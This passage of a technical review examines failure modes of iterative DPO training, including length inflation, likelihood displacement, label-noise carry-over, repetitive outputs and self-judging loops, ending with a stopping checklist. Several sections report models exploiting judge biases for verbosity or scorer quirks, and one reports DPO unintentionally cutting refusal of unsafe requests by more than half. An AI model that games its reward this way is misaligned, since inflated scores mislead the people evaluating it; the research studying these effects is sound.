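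DOTA is harder to reconcile with the unfavourable results, because it relies on a reward model and seeks out pairs with a high c, which DPO struggles most to reverse. Repeated rounds may make this workable. With c = 50 and β = 0.1, one-shot DPO has to reach a margin of 5 to reverse the pair, and by then the pair's weight is close to zero. If the reference model resets each round, five rounds that each reach a margin of 1 would move the model just as far, and the weight would return to one half at the start of each round. This is only a rough guide, because it assumes that the same pair comes back in every round, whereas DOTA generates new pairs. Chen and colleagues also suggest iterative and on-policy training in response to their findings.

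Gao and colleagues' results conflict with those of Qi, Xu and Jin, who keep the kind of pairs that Gao and colleagues discard, yet both groups report gains with fixed preference data. This may be because Gao and colleagues score pairs with versions of the model they are about to train, while Qi and colleagues typically use a different model. A small margin from a different model may mean only that it and the model being trained have learned different things. Without an experiment that applies both rules to the same model and dataset, it isn't clear which rule a developer with ordinary preference data should follow.

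## What goes wrong as rounds accumulate?

Some faults build up because the training loop repeats, whether or not it selects hard examples. A mild bias in the judge or a few wrong labels can affect the next model and the data that model generates.

### Answers grow longer

In the 2024 experiment by Liu and colleagues, plain iterative DPO produced answers nearly three times as long as GPT-4's by the third round. The paper's text reports a length-controlled win rate of 12% at that point, but its results table lists 45.5%, against 57.6% without the length correction. The 12 is probably the difference between those two figures in percentage points. Even so, the model's MT-Bench score fell from 6.59 out of 10 before any DPO to 6.41 at the end of the plain loop.

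A judge's slight preference for longer answers can compound over rounds. Suppose it picks the longer of two equally good answers 60% of the time, which is a reward gap of about 0.4. At β = 0.1, one round trained to its optimum multiplies the odds of the longer answer over the shorter one by about 58. If the reference model updates each round, three rounds multiply the odds by about 190,000. With a fixed reference model, the factor stays at 58. Real training stops well short of these optima, but the bias still favours longer answers in every round.

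Liu and colleagues' remedy adds the difference in length to the margin:

loss = −log σ( m + α · ( |y_c| − |y_r| ) )

Here m is the implicit reward margin, lengths are in tokens and α = 0.02. If the chosen answer is 50 tokens longer, the loss starts as though the pair already had a margin of 1, and the pair's weight drops from 0.5 to 0.27. If the chosen answer is 50 tokens shorter, the weight rises to 0.73. At the optimum, this is the same as subtracting 0.02 per token from the answer's reward.

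With the penalty, average length stayed around 2,000 characters in all three rounds, and the MT-Bench score rose to 7.02. Almost all of the drop in GSM8K accuracy came in the second round, which was the first to use the penalty and the first to train on the model's own answers. Liu and colleagues give no GSM8K scores for the plain loop, so it's unclear whether either change caused the drop.

Shen and colleagues blame part of the problem on the pairs. When Mistral-7B wrote both answers, their average similarity was 0.86, compared with 0.64 for pairs from UltraFeedback. A reward model struggles to rank such similar answers, and DPO pushes them apart anyway. Their method, AIPO, therefore takes account of whether the reference model agrees with the judge. Let s be the log-probability of the chosen answer minus that of the rejected one. Then

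loss = −log σ( β · ( s_policy − (1 + α) · s_ref ) ) + λ · NLL

With α = 0 and λ = 0, this is ordinary DPO. With a positive α, pairs start each round with unequal weights. If αβ = 0.05, a pair that the reference model ranks correctly by a log-probability margin of 20 starts with a weight of 0.73, and one that it misranks by the same margin starts with 0.27. Longer answers tend to have lower total log-probabilities, so the change also tends to reduce the weight of pairs in which the longer answer won. This weighting is close to the opposite of DOTA's selection rule.

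How much AIPO helped depended on the model. With AIPO, Llama 3 8B reached a length-controlled win rate of 46.2% with answers averaging 1,977 characters, while another iterative method, SPPO, reached 38.8% with slightly longer answers. Mistral-7B's answers still averaged 2,423 characters, and correcting for length lowered its win rate from 37.8% to 29.6%. SimPO, which averages log-probabilities over tokens, produced the longest answers of the methods compared, so normalising for length inside the loss isn't enough to prevent long answers.

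The cause persists in newer judges. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five high-quality reward models and found biases involving length, sycophancy and overconfidence. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) reports that preference models favoured verbose answers 60.1% of the time and structured ones 89.5%, so a loop that penalises only length could fill its answers with headings and lists instead.

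### The chosen answer becomes less probable

When DPO lowers the probability of both answers in a pair, the harm depends on which other answers become more likely. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this effect likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. They trained OLMo-1B on a single prompt, a statement, to prefer the one-token reply "No" to "Never". The probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and much of the lost probability went to "Yes".

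This can happen because a model stores each token as a vector, and it computes a token's logit by multiplying that vector with its current hidden state. Training on the pair moves the hidden state in the direction of "No" minus "Never". Suppose the vectors had just two components, with these invented values:

| Token | Disagreement | Emphasis | Change in logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No (chosen) | 1 | 0 | −0.5 |
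| Never (rejected) | 1.5 | 1 | −1.75 |
| Yes | −1 | 0 | +0.5 |

"No" minus "Never" is −0.5 for disagreement and −1 for emphasis. Moving that way lowers "Never" most, so the margin improves as intended. But it also lowers "No" and raises "Yes", because what separates the two answers includes a difference in how strongly they disagree. (Training also adjusts the token vectors, which this example ignores.)

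For longer answers, Razin and colleagues derive a score from the model's hidden states, the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES). If H_c and H_r are the sums of the hidden-state vectors over the chosen and rejected answers,

CHES = H_c · H_r − ‖H_c‖²

A higher score means the model represents the two answers more similarly. Training on groups of 512 UltraFeedback pairs lowered the probability of the chosen answers more in higher-scoring groups and raised it in the lowest-scoring ones. Edit distance, which counts differences in wording, did not predict the losses. So a hard negative that differs from the right answer by one mistake isn't necessarily harmful, and a developer can't identify the harmful pairs by comparing the text.

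Their safety experiment is closer to a real iterative DPO loop. For each unsafe request, they sampled two answers from a model that already refused most such requests, ranked refusals above compliance, and used a reward model to break ties. In over 70% of the pairs, both answers were refusals. After DPO, Llama 3 8B Instruct's refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, even though no pair ranked compliance above refusal.

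As the model improves over successive rounds, pairs in which both answers are good become more common. If a model refuses 80% of unsafe requests, two independent samples for the same request are both refusals at least 64% of the time. At a 95% refusal rate, that rises to at least 90%. Skipping prompts whose answers all score the same removes few of these pairs, because a reward model hardly ever gives two answers exactly the same score.

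Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-normalised CHES scores raised the refusal rate. Keeping up to 15% worked about as well, but beyond that refusals dropped again. Adding a supervised term to the loss also prevented refusals from falling, but raised them less than filtering did. With the 5% cutoff, a loop that needs 20,000 pairs would have to generate 400,000.

Later papers mostly change the loss. *ACPO* (2026), which studies models that handle images and text, constrains the two answers differently so that most of the optimisation pressure falls on the rejected one. In its experiments with standard DPO, the chosen answer's implicit reward rose, then fell back to about +2, while the rejected answer's fell to −25. If these are ordinary implicit rewards, the chosen answer was still more probable than under the reference model, so it had lost only part of its early gain. *Displacement-Resistant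 Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) instead replaces the KL divergence that DPO is based on.

A falling probability isn't always a problem. Shen and colleagues found that their modified margin improved results even while both answers lost probability. Razin and colleagues think displacement is often harmless in general chat, where many other answers are equally good. It is riskier in mathematics because, as *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) points out, only a few answers are correct.

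### Errors carry over through the reference model

Updating the reference model can carry one round's mistakes into the next, because the penalty for drifting from the new reference then discourages correcting them. *TPMM-DPO* measures this effect by randomly swapping a fixed share of the labels in every round. The experiments used Llama 3.2 3B and 12,000 training examples from Anthropic's helpfulness data. The win rates below are against the SFT model.

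| Labels swapped | Iterative DPO, round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | TPMM-DPO, round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 58.2 | 62.0 | 63.9 | 70.8 |
| 10% | 56.8 | 61.5 | 59.7 | 68.4 |
| 30% | 53.0 | 55.4 | 53.2 | 58.9 |
| 50% | 50.6 | 50.1 | 49.0 | 50.1 |
| 70% | 49.2 | 46.7 | 42.8 | 46.4 |

Without noise, every round improved the model. With 10% of labels swapped, the model scored 1.8 points lower after the third round than after the second, and 6.3 points lower on prompts from UltraFeedback, which it hadn't trained on. Swapping 10% of labels doesn't change which answer is preferred on average. If 90% of labels favoured one answer before the swaps, 82% would still favour it afterwards. The late decline therefore suggests that the model was fitting particular wrong labels. The last row is weak evidence about accumulation, because a loop that works properly should get worse when 70% of the labels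 are wrong.

The remedy is to build each new reference model from all the models so far:

θ_ref = α₀θ₀ + α₁θ₁ + … + α_Tθ_T

Each θ is the full set of parameters from one round, and the weights α are positive and sum to one. The method freezes the models and learns only the weights α, to make the merged model favor the chosen answers. An extra term keeps the weights from concentrating on a single model. The merged model serves only as the reference, and the method still outputs the last round's policy.

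At 10% noise, merging in earlier models ended 8.7 points above iterative DPO. A simple average of the models gained 4.0 points, but rDPO gained 6.2 without merging, by correcting the loss for the rate of swapped labels. Merging also added 6.9 points with no noise, so repairing noise can't be the whole explanation. Mixing in earlier models probably also keeps the reference closer to the starting point, which restrains the policy more. The paper didn't include a baseline with a fixed reference model, which would have tested this. With half the labels swapped, merging finished at 50.1%, no better than the SFT model.

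Restarting each round from the original model is a simpler way to stop faults from building up. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) gave models a trait, such as superstitious optimism, and then ran DPO in cycles. The chosen answers always came from the latest model and the rejected ones from the original. This was a deliberately severe test, because no judge ever rejected the latest model's answers. Traits often grew stronger when each cycle continued from the last, in some runs to an extreme, but mostly didn't when each cycle restarted from the original model.

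*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) also found that restarting from the base policy was the most robust choice, though it limited how far the policy could improve. Dong and colleagues found that restarting also takes longer. In the 2025 simulations, overoptimisation shrank with each round because the reward models came closer to the true reward. Repetition is more dangerous when the judge stays fixed while the policy changes.

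### Gains shrink and new faults appear

Iterative DPO can keep raising its target score while the model's outputs get worse in other ways. In *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) ran up to six rounds of DPO on models that describe another model's activations in words. The describing model received a single hidden state, taken after the other model had read a short text, and had to reconstruct the text. It wrote eight reconstructions per text in each round. A separate model answered one question about the text's gist and one about a detail, using only the reconstruction. The reward combined the scores for these answers with the overlap in names and numbers between the reconstruction and the text.

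These are the results for Qwen3-4B describing the activations of Llama 3.1 8B:

| | Question score (0 to 1) | Questions answered | Highly repetitive outputs | Average words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 0.389 | 96.5% | 1.5% | 29 |
| Round 1 | 0.472 | 95.0% | 10.8% | 41 |
| Round 4 | 0.624 | 88.9% | 36.6% | 48 |

The first round raised the score by 0.083, and the next three raised it by about 0.05 each on average. Meanwhile, over a third of the outputs became highly repetitive, and this share reached 55.5% when Mistral-Small-24B described its own activations.

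This happened even though Zhao and colleagues barred highly repetitive outputs from being chosen answers. Their filter excluded an output only if at least half of its four-token sequences were repeats, so an output with 40% repeats could still be chosen. The reward contained no penalty for repetition.

Other losses appeared in tests outside the training data. On one-sentence summaries of patient notes, four rounds of DPO made Llama 3.1 8B better at recovering the main complaint. But its accuracy fell on two details that rarely affected the reward. It dropped from 49% to 27% on the patient's age and from 96% to 70% on the patient's sex, which is no better than guessing the sex without any text.

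Zhao and colleagues chose the round by its validation performance instead of taking the last one, and selected the round-4 model shown in the table. That is sensible, but the question score was still rising as repetition spread, so selecting on that score favours late rounds.

Performance can still decline in later rounds even when the judge makes no mistakes about correctness. In *ImProver 2*, Ahuja, Rowney and colleagues (2026) trained a seven-billion-parameter model to rewrite mathematical proofs in Lean, a language in which a program checks every step. They used Pang and colleagues' loss and mixed each round's data with the previous round's. They trained separately for three goals, and the table shows the average improvement per proof for each.

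| Goal | Before training | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer steps | 0.236 | 0.265 | 0.318 | 0.330 | 0.299 |
| More independent sub-proofs | 0.007 | 0.062 | 0.134 | 0.143 | 0.096 |
| Fewer named lemmas | 0.056 | 0.137 | 0.206 | 0.165 | – |

Ahuja and colleagues suggest that the model soon learns the common improvements, leaving later rounds with narrower or noisier examples. Training for fewer named lemmas also had a side effect: the share of test proofs for which the model produced a valid rewrite fell from 75% before training to 46% in the best round. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because only the trained model received extra context.

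Image generation models can also get worse in later rounds. *BideDPO* (2025) reports a slight decline in the fourth round and suggests that the model had started fitting the quirks of its automated scorer. In *POET* (2025), which trains models to rewrite image prompts, the average win rate rose for six rounds and then fell. Those six rounds, with 10,000 prompts each, had used the whole dataset once, so the decline began when the loop started reusing prompts. The number of passes over the prompts may therefore matter more than the number of rounds.

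### When the model is its own judge

In a self-rewarding loop, the current model writes the answers and also scores them. *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) describes the hope that each round improves the model's judgement as well as its answers, so the next round gets better labels. If its judgement doesn't improve, the model trains on its own mistakes.

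*Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, lists several reasons to doubt models' judgements. Models favour their own outputs, and self-rewarding training can strengthen that bias. They can also prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, or give different verdicts when they judge the same answer twice.

A simple case shows what repetition does to self-judgement. The analysis in *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) uses the model's own log-probability as the reward. Putting that reward into the formula for the best policy, with the current model as the reference, gives

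π_next(y|x) ∝ π(y|x)^(1 + 1/β)

At β = 0.1, the exponent is 11. If a model gives the right answer 60% of the time and one wrong answer 40%, a round trained to its optimum raises the right answer to about 99%. If the percentages are reversed, the right answer falls to about 1%. Such a loop reinforces the model's most common answer, which helps only where that answer is right. It also reduces variety, so where the most common answer is wrong, later rounds produce fewer right answers to learn from.

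Variety can fall with an outside judge too. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) found that DPO on a small Pythia model concentrated probability on outputs the model was already confident in, while both answers in each preference pair became less likely. But variety doesn't always fall. In Roe and colleagues' cycles, the model's outputs at first became less predictable as the trait grew, and variety dropped in the runs where the text also became incoherent.

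Using a separate language model as the judge doesn't necessarily help. Shen and colleagues ranked Mistral-7B's answers with three different judges and trained for one round on each set of labels. The length-controlled win rate was 21.0% when the model judged itself, 20.5% with the larger Mixtral as judge, and 23.9% with the PairRM reward model. In this test, having a judge trained to compare answers mattered more than having one separate from the model being trained. In the APT experiments, however, self-judging removed almost all of the benefit.

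### When to stop, and what to check

These failures support a stopping procedure along the following lines, although none of the experiments tested it as a whole:

1. Before training, set aside one group of prompts for choosing the round and another for the final evaluation. Choose a judge that the loop doesn't train against.
2. After each round, measure the target score. Separately measure length, repetition, false answers and refusals of unsafe requests, along with some abilities the loop doesn't train, such as arithmetic in a chat loop.
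3. Stop when the target score clearly falls, or when another measure crosses a limit set in advance.
4. Keep the model from every round, and release the best one that stays within the limits.

The limits in step 3 matter because the target score may never fall. In Zhao and colleagues' experiment, a 10% ceiling on repetitive outputs would have ruled out even the first round in the table, and the developers would have had to change the reward or the filter before continuing. Measuring the probability of the chosen answers takes little compute, but it can't replace sampling new answers because it doesn't show whether the lost probability has gone to a paraphrase or to the opposite reply.

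Different goals may also need different numbers of rounds. Ahuja and colleagues trained until validation performance fell, and kept a separate model for each goal because performance on one peaked in the second round and on the others in the third. A developer who needs a single model has to decide beforehand how much of one ability to give up for another.

A small drop in win rate isn't enough reason to stop. With 1,000 test prompts, a win rate near 60% has a standard error of about 1.5 points, and the difference between two independent measurements has a standard error of about 2.2 points. The 1.8-point fall in *TPMM-DPO* could therefore be noise, but the 6.3-point fall on unfamiliar prompts probably isn't. Running another round or testing on more prompts would help settle doubtful cases. The highest of several noisy scores also tends to overstate the chosen model's performance, so the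 final evaluation needs prompts that weren't used to choose it.
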